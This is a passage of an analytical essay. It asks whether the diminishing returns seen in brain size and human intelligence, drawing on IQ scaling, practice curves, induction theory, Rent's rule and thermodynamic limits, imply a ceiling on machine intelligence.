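Severe *hydrocephalus* is a more extreme test of whether brain volume matters than comparisons among healthy people. In this condition, fluid builds up in the cavities inside the brain and presses the surrounding tissue against the skull. *Long-term memory* (Forsdyke, 2014) revisits 600 treated patients whom the British paediatrician John Lorber studied. In 60 of them, fluid filled 95% of the skull, yet half of those 60 had above-average IQs. One was a student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics, whose brain tissue was about a millimetre thick in places where it is normally 4.5 centimetres. Forsdyke concludes that how much people can remember may not scale with brain size.

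Many scientists doubted Lorber's findings, with good reason. He worked from early brain scans and couldn't say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150. If his figures are right, half of these patients had an above-average IQ, the same share as in any ordinary group. It is hard to believe that losing most of their brain tissue did them no harm on average. Forsdyke's subject is long-term memory, which nobody tested directly in these patients.

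Forsdyke says two later cases confirm Lorber's work. One is a French civil servant whose IQ he places in the low normal range. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (2007), which described the case, reports a measured IQ of 75, lower than about 95% of people. The other is a Brazilian patient without symptoms, but the team that reported this case also published a scan of someone with equally enlarged brain cavities who had been severely impaired since childhood.

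Lorber thought that the brain must have a great deal of spare capacity. Others point to its *plasticity*, the ability of healthy tissue to take over the work of damaged tissue. Forsdyke doubts that either explanation can account for a brain with 5% of its normal volume. He even leaves open the possibility that memories are stored outside the body, though he would bet against it. A simpler possibility is that fluid had compressed much of the tissue without destroying it, so the patients had lost a much larger share of their brain volume than of their neurons. No one has examined such a brain under a microscope after death to check. These cases are a reason to be careful about inferring ability from volume on a scan, but they aren't evidence of what adding tissue to a healthy brain would do.

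### Why IQ gives no exponent

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so the correlation of 0.24 doesn't show that extra brain volume adds very little intelligence. If brain volumes varied half as much as they do, and each extra cubic centimetre still made the same difference to test scores, the correlation would drop to about 0.12.

If the standard deviation of brain volume is about 120 cm³, 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation equals 3 points per 100 cm³. Extrapolating that slope to Hofman's 3,500 cm³ gives an IQ of about 163. This estimate is very unreliable because 3,500 cm³ is far beyond the largest healthy human brains. The relationship also may not be causal, since good childhood nutrition, for example, could improve both brain growth and test scores.

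A deeper problem with the number 163 is that IQ is a ranking. Test designers give their questions to a large sample of people, rank the results, and convert them to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, and 163 would mean better than all but about one in 75,000. Neither number measures *how much* better, just as finishing positions in a race don't show the runners' speeds. Someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. If everyone became far better at reasoning, the designers would rescale the scores to keep the average at 100.

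Going back to the raw scores doesn't help, because the ratio between them depends on which questions are on the test. If Ann answers 40 questions correctly and Ben answers 20, her score is twice his. Adding 20 easy questions that both can answer would reduce the ratio to one and a half, 60 to 40, without any change in their abilities.

Power laws work well for quantities with a true zero and a fixed unit. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025), for example, fits them to human energy use. In 2014, the average person in the United States used 9,500 watts through technology and the average person in South Sudan used 200, so it makes sense to say that the first used 47 times as much. Without a unit like the watt, an exponent for intelligence would have no definite meaning. A claim that intelligence levels off as brains grow would have no definite meaning either, because stretching the top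 of the scale can make a flattening curve rise steadily. IQ has this problem because it was designed to compare people with one another, though other measures of intelligence may avoid it.

### How much does practice help?

The time it takes to complete a task does have a proper unit. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of skill acquisition and the law of practice*, collected results from tasks as different as rolling cigars and reading upside-down text. In all of them, they argued, the time needed falls as a power of the number of attempts:

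T = A + B·N^−α.

Here T is the time for attempt N, A is the shortest time the person can ever reach, B is the part of the time that practice can remove, and α sets how fast that part shrinks. This relationship became known as the *power law of practice*, and for many years psychologists treated it as one of their few real laws.

The main rival is an exponential curve:

T = A + B·e^−cN.

On the exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that can still be saved, while on the power curve that fraction keeps getting smaller. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds on the first attempt and 5 seconds on the tenth, and nobody can do it in less than 2 seconds. The time T on attempt N is then T = 2 + 8·N^−0.426 under the power law and T = 2 + 8.92·e^−0.109N under the exponential.

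| Attempt | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 s | 10.0 s |
| 10 | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 30 | 3.9 s | 2.3 s |
| 100 | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |
| 1,000 | 2.4 s | 2.0 s |

The curves match at the first and tenth attempts but differ widely at the hundredth. By then, the learner has almost no improvement left on the exponential curve, but on the power law can still get more than a second faster, with most of that gain taking thousands of attempts.

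Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000), in *The power law repealed*, fitted power-law and exponential curves to 7,910 learning series from 475 people. The exponential fitted better in every dataset that hadn't been averaged. They explained the earlier results as a side effect of averaging. If everyone follows an exponential but some people learn faster than others, the fast learners stop improving early, while the slow ones keep the average falling long afterwards. The average then looks like a power law, though no individual follows one.

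This should caution anyone who infers a limit from a smooth curve. Psychologists' curves fit the data very well but had the wrong shape for individuals, and estimates of how much improvement is left depend on the shape. Even with the right curve, the floor A applies only to one person doing one task in one way. Two-finger typists will eventually stop getting faster, but if they learn to use all ten fingers, they start on a new curve with a lower floor.

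### Seven items, four items and 10 bits per second

*Working memory* holds the information a person is currently using, such as a phone number they are about to dial. George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* made the limit of about seven items famous. Nelson Cowan later argued, in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), that the limit is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Both limits are measured in *chunks*, units that already mean something to the person. The letters F, B and I are one chunk for most English speakers but three for someone who has never heard of the FBI.

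Chunks make this limit less restrictive than it sounds. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon's *Acquisition of a memory skill* (1980) describes a student who practised remembering digits for more than 230 hours. His span rose from 7 digits to 79. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times. His span for letters stayed at about six, so his working memory probably hadn't grown. He had learned to use his long-term memory, which is much larger, so the limit on his working memory was a poor guide to how many digits he could remember.

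Zheng and Meister (2025) propose a more general limit in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information per second, whatever the task. Their simplest example is an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. "Bit" has the same meaning here as in a language model's loss.

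The same method works for other skills. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. Champions who solve the cube blindfolded can memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly all of this. They consider it a mystery why the brain needs so many neurons to produce so little output.

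Estimates of how fast people process information depend heavily on what counts as information. Zheng and Meister put speech at about 13 bits per second. Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, get 39 for speech in 17 languages, largely because they predict each syllable only from the one before it, while a listener can use the whole conversation. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the 10-bit estimate ignores the constant control of movement. A typist also has to keep her balance on the chair and guide ten fingers through the air, which would add many more bits. This seems to be a valid criticism of 10 bits per second as a figure for the whole brain, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that deliberate choices are slow.

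The more serious problem with using the estimate to predict the limits of intelligence is that it measures how fast a system gives answers, which is very different from how difficult a problem the system can solve. A mathematician who spends a year deciding whether a conjecture is true and then answers "yes" has produced one bit, while an old computer copying a file produces millions of bits per second.

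### What if a learner had fewer limits?

Thomas Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* explains features of the human mind as results of its limits. People have a short life in which to learn, so they need to learn from few examples, which requires good expectations about the world before they begin. They can't enlarge their brains, so they break problems into parts and choose carefully what to think about. They also can't copy what they know into someone else's head, so they have to put it into words or demonstrate it. This is why language and teaching matter so much, and how knowledge accumulates as culture.

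A machine can have much looser limits. It can practise a game for many human lifetimes, use more processors when a problem is hard, and pass on everything it has learned by copying its parameters. A person speaking at 13 bits per second conveys about 6 kilobytes in an hour. If Griffiths is right, much of what psychologists have measured in people reflects the problem humans have to solve, so we shouldn't expect a learner with a different problem to have the same learning curve or memory span.

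His proposal is an interpretation of known facts and would be hard to test directly, since researchers cannot give a person a second brain or centuries more time to learn. It also supports the growth argument less than one might expect, because removing a limit removes the pressure to develop ways of coping with it. A machine that can study a million examples has less need to learn from three, so it may greatly outperform people when examples are plentiful and still do worse than a child when they are scarce.

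## When is it sound to carry a finding from one kind of system to another?

People usually present the limit argument as a single step: human brains have run into diminishing returns, so machines will level off near the human level. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. A pattern in brains continues beyond the sizes that anyone has measured.
2. The measured quantity, such as the volume of some part of the brain, determines how well a brain thinks.
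3. Humans are already close to the best value of that quantity.
4. Whatever causes the limit in brains also acts in artificial systems.
5. An artificial system can't get around the limit by using more resources or a different design.

If all five premises are true, artificial systems will level off near the human level. The table shows what remains of the argument if only one is false.

| False premise | What the other four still support |
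|---|---|
| The pattern continues beyond the measured sizes | Brains gain less and less from growth up to human size, but larger ones could break the pattern |
| The measured quantity determines how well a brain thinks | Brain anatomy has a limit, but thinking may not |
| Humans are close to the best value | Machines have a limit, but it could be far above the human level |
| The cause of the limit acts in artificial systems | Brains level off near the human level, but machines may not |
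| No artificial system can get around the limit | Some machines level off near the human level, but others may not |

Writers can easily stretch a claim about brains to cover everything that thinks. Early in his review, Hofman writes that the limit to "any intelligent system" lies in how much information it can integrate and compare with its memories in the shortest time. In a later section he says nearly the same of "any neural system". All his measurements come from brains, so they can support only the claim about neural systems.

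An argument with this many premises can also seem stronger than it is. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. The conclusion could still be right for a reason unrelated to brains, such as a shortage of training data.

Anyone who infers from human evolution that machines can go far beyond us, as in the growth argument, makes similar assumptions. They assume that a trend continues, that it is a trend in ability, and that whatever produced it in our ancestors will work in machines.

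### Three brains and three curves

It's hard to know whether a pattern continues, because very different curves can fit the data from the same few brains. In one of Hofman's figures, a macaque's brain weighs 95 grams, a chimpanzee's 420 and a human's 1,350, so the largest is only 14 times as heavy as the smallest. Suppose the three species scored 30, 64 and 100 on a hypothetical test of ability that, unlike IQ, had a proper unit.

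A power law fits them fairly well:

score = 3.86 × m^0.456,

where m is brain mass in grams. So does a curve that levels off:

score = C / (1 + (k/m)^h).

Here C is the ceiling, k is the brain mass at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and h sets how sharply the curve bends. The table uses one version with a ceiling of 200 (k = 1,350, h = 0.65) and another with a ceiling of 125 (k = 342, h = 0.95).

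| Brain | Invented score | Power law | Ceiling of 200 | Ceiling of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque, 95 g | 30 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| Chimpanzee, 420 g | 64 | 61 | 64 | 69 |
| Human, 1,350 g | 100 | 103 | 100 | 98 |
| 100 times human size, 135 kg | none | about 840 | 190 | 125 |

Every curve fits every score to within 5 points, and a test on a few dozen animals could easily be off by that much. But at 100 times human size, the curves predict scores ranging from 125 to 840. Humans have already achieved most of what is possible if the ceiling is 125 and half of it if the ceiling is 200, while the power law has no ceiling.

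Testing smaller monkeys wouldn't help much, because the three curves' predictions are close together for small brains. For the squirrel monkey in the figure, whose brain weighs 22 grams, they predict 16, 13 and 9. A brain of 4.6 kilograms would be far more useful, because the predictions there are further apart, at 181, 138 and 115. But animals with brains that large, such as elephants, aren't primates, so a low score could be due to their different design.

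Researchers have the same problem with real data on AI. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks that it completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR found that time horizons were growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve matched the data closely, and its turning point, after which growth slows, was in June 2025. They considered continued exponential growth plausible too, because data alone can't rule out either curve.

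Later models have already passed that curve's ceiling. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5 was released two months after the turning point, and METR's table of January 2026 gave it a time horizon of 214 minutes, so the ceiling would be about seven hours at most. In May 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. An S-curve with a later turning point could still fit.

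Ge and colleagues also show how growth can look unlimited when it comes from a series of technologies that each have a limit. They treat a model's ability as the product of several technologies, such as basic language modelling and step-by-step reasoning. Each technology levels off, but the product keeps growing quickly as long as new ones arrive. If this has been happening, we can infer little about the limit on AI from a limit on one technology, and continued growth depends on further breakthroughs.

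Even when a curve fits, the quantity on its vertical axis may be a poor measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They could discover this because they had thousands of successes and failures to compare with the task lengths, whereas Hofman's model has no such results to compare with brain volume.

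### Copper, emeralds and wax

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why some patterns extend to new cases and others don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* compares two inferences that have the same form. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that isn't evidence that every man in the room is. The same difference appears in hypothetical cases. If the spoon in your hand were copper, it would conduct electricity, but if another man walked into the room, he wouldn't have to be a third son.

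Goodman's best-known example uses an invented colour, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

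The evidence on brains is ambiguous in a similar way. Suppose every brain ever measured gained less and less from growing. That would fit both the claim that all thinking systems gain less and less from growing and the narrower claim that systems made of neurons do. The two claims differ only about systems without neurons, such as computers, so no amount of data on animals can show which is right.

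Goodman's own solution was that people prefer *entrenched* terms, meaning those with a long record of use in predictions, such as "green". "Neuron" and "primate" have such a record in biology. "Thinking system", in a sense that includes computers, has much less of one, because brains were the only examples for most of history. This is a reason to be cautious about the broader claim, but a fairly weak one, because a term's record partly depends on what people happened to study.

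John Norton's answer is easier to apply to brains and machines. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argues that no universal rule separates good inductive inferences from bad ones. A good inference relies on some fact about its particular subject, which is why he says that "all induction is local". For example, if a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, chemists can conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. They can't conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do, since "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures.

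We can soundly carry a finding from brains to machines only if the two are alike in a way that bears on the finding. For example, primates share a rule relating brain size to number of neurons that rodents don't follow, so a finding about some primate brains is better evidence about other primates than about rodents. Calling both brains and computers "thinking systems" seems to be an even weaker basis for carrying findings over, because the term groups them by what they do and not by how they work.

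A law of physics could provide the missing fact, since brains and computers both obey it. But then the evidence that machines have a limit would come from physics, and the brain would only be an illustration.

Richard Dawid, one critic of Norton's theory, describes an imaginary situation where an inductive inference seems reasonable even though no local fact supports it. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, defends the theory against him. Even if Dawid is right, his objection doesn't help the limit argument much, because we know a great deal about how brains and computers differ.

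### Are machines more like mice or rats?

Medical researchers test chemicals on animals to learn what would happen to people, so they constantly face the problem of carrying findings from one system to another. The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote a book about this problem, *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in detail in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

Steel uses the term *simple induction* for assuming that a result carries over unless there is a known reason it wouldn't. This approach is flawed because the less researchers know, the easier the assumption is to justify. For example, someone who knows nothing about computers knows of no reason why the limits of brains wouldn't apply to computers.

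Checking that the cause works the same way in both systems would be better, but it leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To confirm that a chemical acts in people as it does in rats, researchers seem to need to know already how it acts in people, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers break the process into stages and compare species only at the stages where an important difference is most likely, so they don't have to trace the whole process in people. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Giving it to people to find out which animal they resemble would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species break it down.

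The early stage of this process was similar in mice, rats and humans. At the next stage, mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the toxin then attached to DNA and caused a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were.

Hofman's limit also has stages. More processing units need more wiring, the wiring crowds out other parts, and thinking suffers. The first stage is similar in computers, since a larger computer has more units that need to communicate. The second stage probably differs, because engineers can make a computer bigger to fit everything in. Longer wires may still cause delays, but that would be a different limit from the one Hofman calculated.

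Steel recommends looking at the late stages of a process where possible, because earlier differences often show up there. In this case the last stage is how well the system thinks, and researchers can observe that directly in machines by building larger and smaller versions and testing them. We therefore don't need to study brains as a substitute for machines that already exist.

A substitute would be useful for studying machines that nobody has built yet, but we can't compare their stages with a brain's until we know their design. Today's machines are probably a better guide than brains, though they could also be a poor guide if the design is new.

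Philosophers disagree about how widely Steel's method works. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) argues that the method is unlikely to help in typical economic and policy research. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* calls it the best analysis so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* draws on the development of statins and finds that extrapolation is more reliable when researchers show more directly that the mechanisms are similar. Nobody has shown that the mechanisms behind Hofman's limit are similar in computers.

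*Models and mechanisms* points out that we sometimes need to extrapolate between systems that differ in ways that matter. One way is to estimate only a minimum effect. Aflatoxin attached to DNA less often in rats than in human cells, so Steel suggests that its effect in rats may be a lower bound on its effect in people.

Brains can similarly give us a minimum for what machines could do. A human brain runs on about 15 watts and can prove theorems, so a physical system can prove theorems on 15 watts. This is true no matter what causes the brain's limits. But we can't infer the most a physical system could do from a single example.

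### Could humans already be the maximum?

Kevin Kelly thinks people who expect superhuman AI should have to justify that expectation too. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he points out that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as scientists know, and infers that intelligence is probably finite as well. He then asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

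It is reasonable to ask anyone who is sure the limit of intelligence is far above us how they know we haven't already reached it. But something can be finite and still have a great deal of room to grow. A cheetah runs at about 30 metres per second, and light travels about ten million times faster. Before anyone knew about the speed of light, people would have had no good reason to think the cheetah had reached the maximum possible speed, even though they couldn't have proved it hadn't.

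We couldn't learn much about where the limit is by answering Kelly with probabilities, because the result would depend almost entirely on the range we chose. Suppose intelligence had a proper unit, and all we knew was that the limit lay somewhere between the human level and a million times that level, with every tenfold step equally likely. The chance that the limit was less than twice the human level would be 5%. If the range went up to only ten times the human level, the chance would be 30%.

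Another of Kelly's claims makes it less likely that machines would stop at our level. He argues that the material a mind runs on greatly affects how it thinks, so silicon minds will be very different from ours. He compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with propellers and fixed wings, a method unknown in nature. If he's right about this, the limits of brain tissue are a poor guide to the limits of silicon. (Kelly also doubts that intelligence has a single scale, and he says he could be wrong about all of this.)

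In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles gives a reason for thinking that humans are as intelligent as anything can be, at least among living things. He argues that group life keeps most animals from becoming very intelligent. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, so they have to live in smaller groups. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Humans got past this limit when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which allowed them to form much larger groups.

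From then on, Miles argues, culture held groups together, and natural selection no longer favoured greater intelligence. He expects the same of any intelligent species and predicts that aliens will have an average IQ of around 100.

Culture probably doesn't end natural selection. People still differ in how many children they have, and culture can create new selection pressures. For example, the ability to digest milk as an adult spread after people began keeping dairy animals. Miles also generalises from only one species, which is very little evidence about the rest of the universe. Since an IQ of 100 is the human average by definition, it isn't clear what it would mean for aliens to have the same average.

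Even if Miles is right, selection for intelligence could have stopped far below the highest level possible. He applies his claim only to intelligence that evolves naturally. He worries that AI will lack compassion, but he doesn't argue that it can't surpass us.

Walsh saw little reason to place a limit on machine intelligence either near the human level or far beyond it, even though a limit near the human level would have supported his argument against runaway growth. He thinks the physical limits on electronic or quantum machines are likely to be much higher than the biological limits on brains. In 2016 he predicted that AI would surpass humans in 30 or 40 years.

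He also warns against treating human intelligence as special, since Copernicus and Darwin showed that we were less special than we had thought. He is arguing against the idea that AI will suddenly take off once it reaches the human level, but the warning applies equally to the idea that AI will stop there. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the limit for every possible machine were the level that humans happened to reach.

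Coincidences happen, so this isn't a proof. But it means that the limit argument works only if people and machines share a constraint and there is a reason it would take effect at the human level. Anyone who expects machines to become a million times more capable than people also has to explain why no limit would stop them sooner.

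## Which limits hold for every physical computer, and which only for brains?

Brains and computers share some constraints. Both have to send signals through space, both turn energy into heat, and both face problems that take a huge number of steps to solve. But a shared constraint can limit one far less than the other. Every computer has to wait for signals to arrive, for example, but only animals have to wait for pulses to travel along axons.

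The table compares some limits that are much tighter for brains.

| Limit | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Space | About 1,400 cm³ | One building or several |
| Power | About 20 watts | 400,000 watts for one supercomputer |
| Fastest long-distance signals | Tens of metres per second | About 200,000 km per second in optical fibre |
| Experience | About 470,000 waking hours in 80 years | Many copies can learn at once |
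| Passing on knowledge | About 13 bits per second by speech | 100 billion bits per second on a fast network link |

*Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence* (Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that a brain has to fit inside its skull, while AI developers can add servers. Data centres also have no equivalent of the birth canal. According to *Information Thermodynamics*, the supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project used to simulate brain tissue in detail drew 20,000 times as much power as a brain. This makes the machine look very inefficient, but it also means that engineers can give a machine far more power than a person's food supplies to the brain.

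The difference in copying is even larger. Hofman cites an estimate that the human brain can store 1.25 × 10¹² bytes. At Zheng and Meister's rate for speech, a person would need about 24,000 years to speak that much, while the network link in the table would carry it in 100 seconds. Copying also eases the limit on how much can be learned in one lifetime. A thousand copies of a program could gather 470,000 hours of experience in 20 days, though merging what they learned into one system is harder than copying a finished one. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) lists copying among the advantages of software, along with working without sleep and editing its own source code.

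### Signal delay in seconds and in steps

The fastest axons cross the human cortex in about 1 to 5 milliseconds. In that time, light in an optical fibre covers 200 to 1,000 km. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain sends one across the cortex.

But a computer also goes through many more steps while a signal travels. A processor running at 1 gigahertz completes a billion clock cycles per second, each long enough for a simple operation. Light takes 100 nanoseconds to travel through 20 metres of fibre, or about 100 cycles. A neuron needs about 2 milliseconds to pass a signal across a synapse, so a signal crosses the cortex in the time the brain takes for only one or two such steps.

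| | Human cortex | 1 GHz processor and 20 m of fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one step | About 2 ms | 1 ns |
| Time for a signal to cross | 1–5 ms | 100 ns |
| Steps that fit into the crossing time | 0.5–2.5 | 100 |

The machine's signal arrives 10,000 to 50,000 times sooner than the brain's, but the machine waits 40 to 200 times longer relative to its own speed. To cut the wait to one clock cycle, engineers would have to shrink the machine to 20 cm across, about the size of a human head.

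This matters more for a fast machine's design than for what it can achieve. The machine has to keep most of its work local, much as a brain does. But even if every step of a problem needed an answer from the far end of the fibre, the machine could make 10 million crossings per second, compared with at most 1,000 for the brain.

Brains also can't use their fastest axons everywhere. Thick, well-insulated axons use much more energy even when they aren't firing, according to *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* explains that large brains keep many thin, slow axons partly because they lack room for thicker ones. Still, typical brain rhythms often have about the same frequency in species with very different brain sizes, and *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* reports evidence that thicker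 and better insulated axons make up for the longer distances in larger brains.

### Rent's rule

Wiring is a better candidate for a law that applies to brains and machines alike. A computer chip consists of logic gates joined by wires. In the 1960s, an engineer called Rent noticed that the number of wires leaving a block of a chip follows a power law:

C = k·n^p.

Here n is the number of gates in the block, C is the number of connections that cross its boundary, k is a constant, and p is the *Rent exponent*.

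If gates in a three-dimensional grid connected only to their nearest neighbours, only the gates at the surface of a block would connect to the outside. The exponent would then be 2/3, because a cube's surface grows as the 2/3 power of its volume. In a flat grid, it would be 1/2. A higher exponent means a network has more long-distance links than a grid. High-performance processors have higher exponents than simple memory chips.

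Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) tested whether nervous systems follow the same rule in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains*. They studied a standard test chip with 440 gates, 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and two maps of the human brain. One map had 104 regions and was based on scans of 259 people. Two regions counted as connected if their volumes tended to vary together from person to person, which is rather indirect evidence of a connection. The other map had 1,000 regions and was based on nerve fibres traced in scans of five people.

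The team measured the exponent in two ways. For the *topological* exponent, they used software to split each network into halves, quarters and so on, ignoring where the parts were and cutting as few connections as possible each time. For the *physical* exponent, they used the parts' actual positions, placing 5,000 boxes of random sizes over each network and counting the parts inside each box and the connections crossing its sides. They also rewired the networks, once at random and once to make the wires as short as possible.

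| Network | Physical exponent | Topological exponent | Topological, random wiring | Topological, shortest wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Worm | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Human brain, 104 regions | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Human brain, 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The original topological exponents for the chip, the worm and the human are all between 0.73 and 0.78, a narrow range for such different systems, and all are higher than a three-dimensional grid would give. Each network could have had shorter wiring, but only by losing many of its long-distance links. Bassett and colleagues think that brains evolved, and chips were designed, to use extra wire because it allows a richer pattern of connections.

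The similar exponents are weaker evidence than they look, though. The worm's exponent is 0.77 ± 0.06, which is indistinguishable from the 0.79 of a randomly wired network. The chip's physical exponent is also well above its topological one, so its layout used wire less efficiently than the two nervous systems did. The researchers had to generate that layout themselves with an optimisation program, and they tested only one small chip.

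A more convincing result is that the human exponent predicts a pattern across other species. The number of fibres that cross a slice through white matter depends on the area of the slice, which grows as the 2/3 power of white matter volume W. If the number of processing elements grows in proportion to grey matter volume G, Rent's rule gives W^(2/3) ∝ G^p, and therefore

W ∝ G^(1.5p).

White matter should grow as grey matter to the power 1.24, based on the exponent of 0.83 from the first human map. Two earlier studies of mammals found 1.22 and 1.24, and Hofman's figures for primates imply 1.26. The second human map predicts 1.17, but this may be too low because the map's method tends to miss long fibres.

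The derivation assumes that a slice of white matter has the same number of connections per square centimetre in every species. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* casts doubt on this, because its calculations for rodents suggest that axons get thicker as the cortex gains neurons. But a calculation using the weight of white matter instead of its volume suggests almost no thickening. White matter also scales differently in rodents and primates, so one Rent exponent probably doesn't fit all mammals exactly.

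Even so, Rent's rule is the strongest case of a scaling law that holds for both brains and machines. It is backed by the kind of shared fact that Norton asks for, since brains and chips both have to fit a complicated pattern of connections into ordinary space, and both use resources for every millimetre of wire.

But the rule doesn't set an upper limit. With an exponent of 0.75, doubling the number of gates multiplies the connections leaving a block by only 1.68. Wires do get longer as parts are added. In the theory of chip design, for n parts and an exponent of p, the average wire length grows as n^(p − 1/2) on a flat chip and n^(p − 2/3) in three dimensions, measured in gaps between neighbouring parts. A thousand times as many parts would make the average wire 5.6 times longer on the chip and 1.8 times longer in a solid block. Wiring therefore becomes a bigger problem as any computer grows,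 and more so for flat chips than for brains, but chips have kept growing anyway.

### Energy, heat and noise

Moving information also takes energy. On a chip, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), but fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, over 60,000 times as much (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*). Brains have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Dialog between artificial intelligence & natural intelligence* cites an estimate that computing in the cortex uses 0.1 watts and long-distance communication uses 3.5 watts.

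Wu and colleagues tested a remedy that neurons use. A neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, each do some processing before the cell sends out one combined signal. Image-recognition networks with similar branches did about as well as ordinary networks of the same complexity, sometimes with only a quarter as many units sending signals to the next layer. A better design can therefore greatly reduce the effect of a constraint that brains and computers share, without removing it.

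The energy a computer uses ends up as heat, which it has to get rid of. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, says that energy supply and heat loss ultimately limit the processing power of all computers except perhaps quantum ones. He adds that energy severely limits the brain because neurons run on so little of it for their size, which restricts how much information they can carry and how well they handle noise.

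The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum amount of heat. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computation that erased nothing could in principle use less.

Reliable parts need more energy than this because heat makes particles jostle, which can knock a switch over its energy barrier. For a barrier of height E, the chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT) on each attempt. To reduce that chance to one in 10¹⁵, the barrier has to be about 35 kT, or 50 times Landauer's minimum. The same relationship applies to ion channels and transistors.

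Present chips and neurons are both a long way above the minimum:

| Process | Energy | Multiple of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Chip adds two 32-bit numbers | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | About 200,000, if it erases 32 bits |
| Chip fetches the numbers from memory | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ J | About 7 billion, if it erases 64 bits |
| Blowfly processes one bit of visual information | 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | About 300,000 to 17 million |

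The blowfly figure is a range because the published numbers are inconsistent. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that the fly's neural tissue uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit and equates this with 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use. But 10,000 molecules of ATP release only about 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Even the lower figure is hundreds of thousands of times the minimum.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, disagree. They calculate that the human brain uses only 1.26 times Landauer's minimum, which would leave it almost no room to become more efficient. They got this figure from a simulation rather than a measurement. They simulated groups of neurons arranged on spheres, counted the patterns of activity each group could produce, and scaled the result up to 86 billion neurons. This gave the brain a storage capacity of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes,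 six million times the estimate Hofman cites. The answer depends so heavily on what counts as stored information that we can't learn much from it about how close the brain is to a physical limit.

Even if Ma and Guo are right, Landauer's minimum limits the energy needed to erase each bit, not the number of bits a computer can process. A computer that is less energy-efficient than a brain can still outperform it if it has enough power and cooling.

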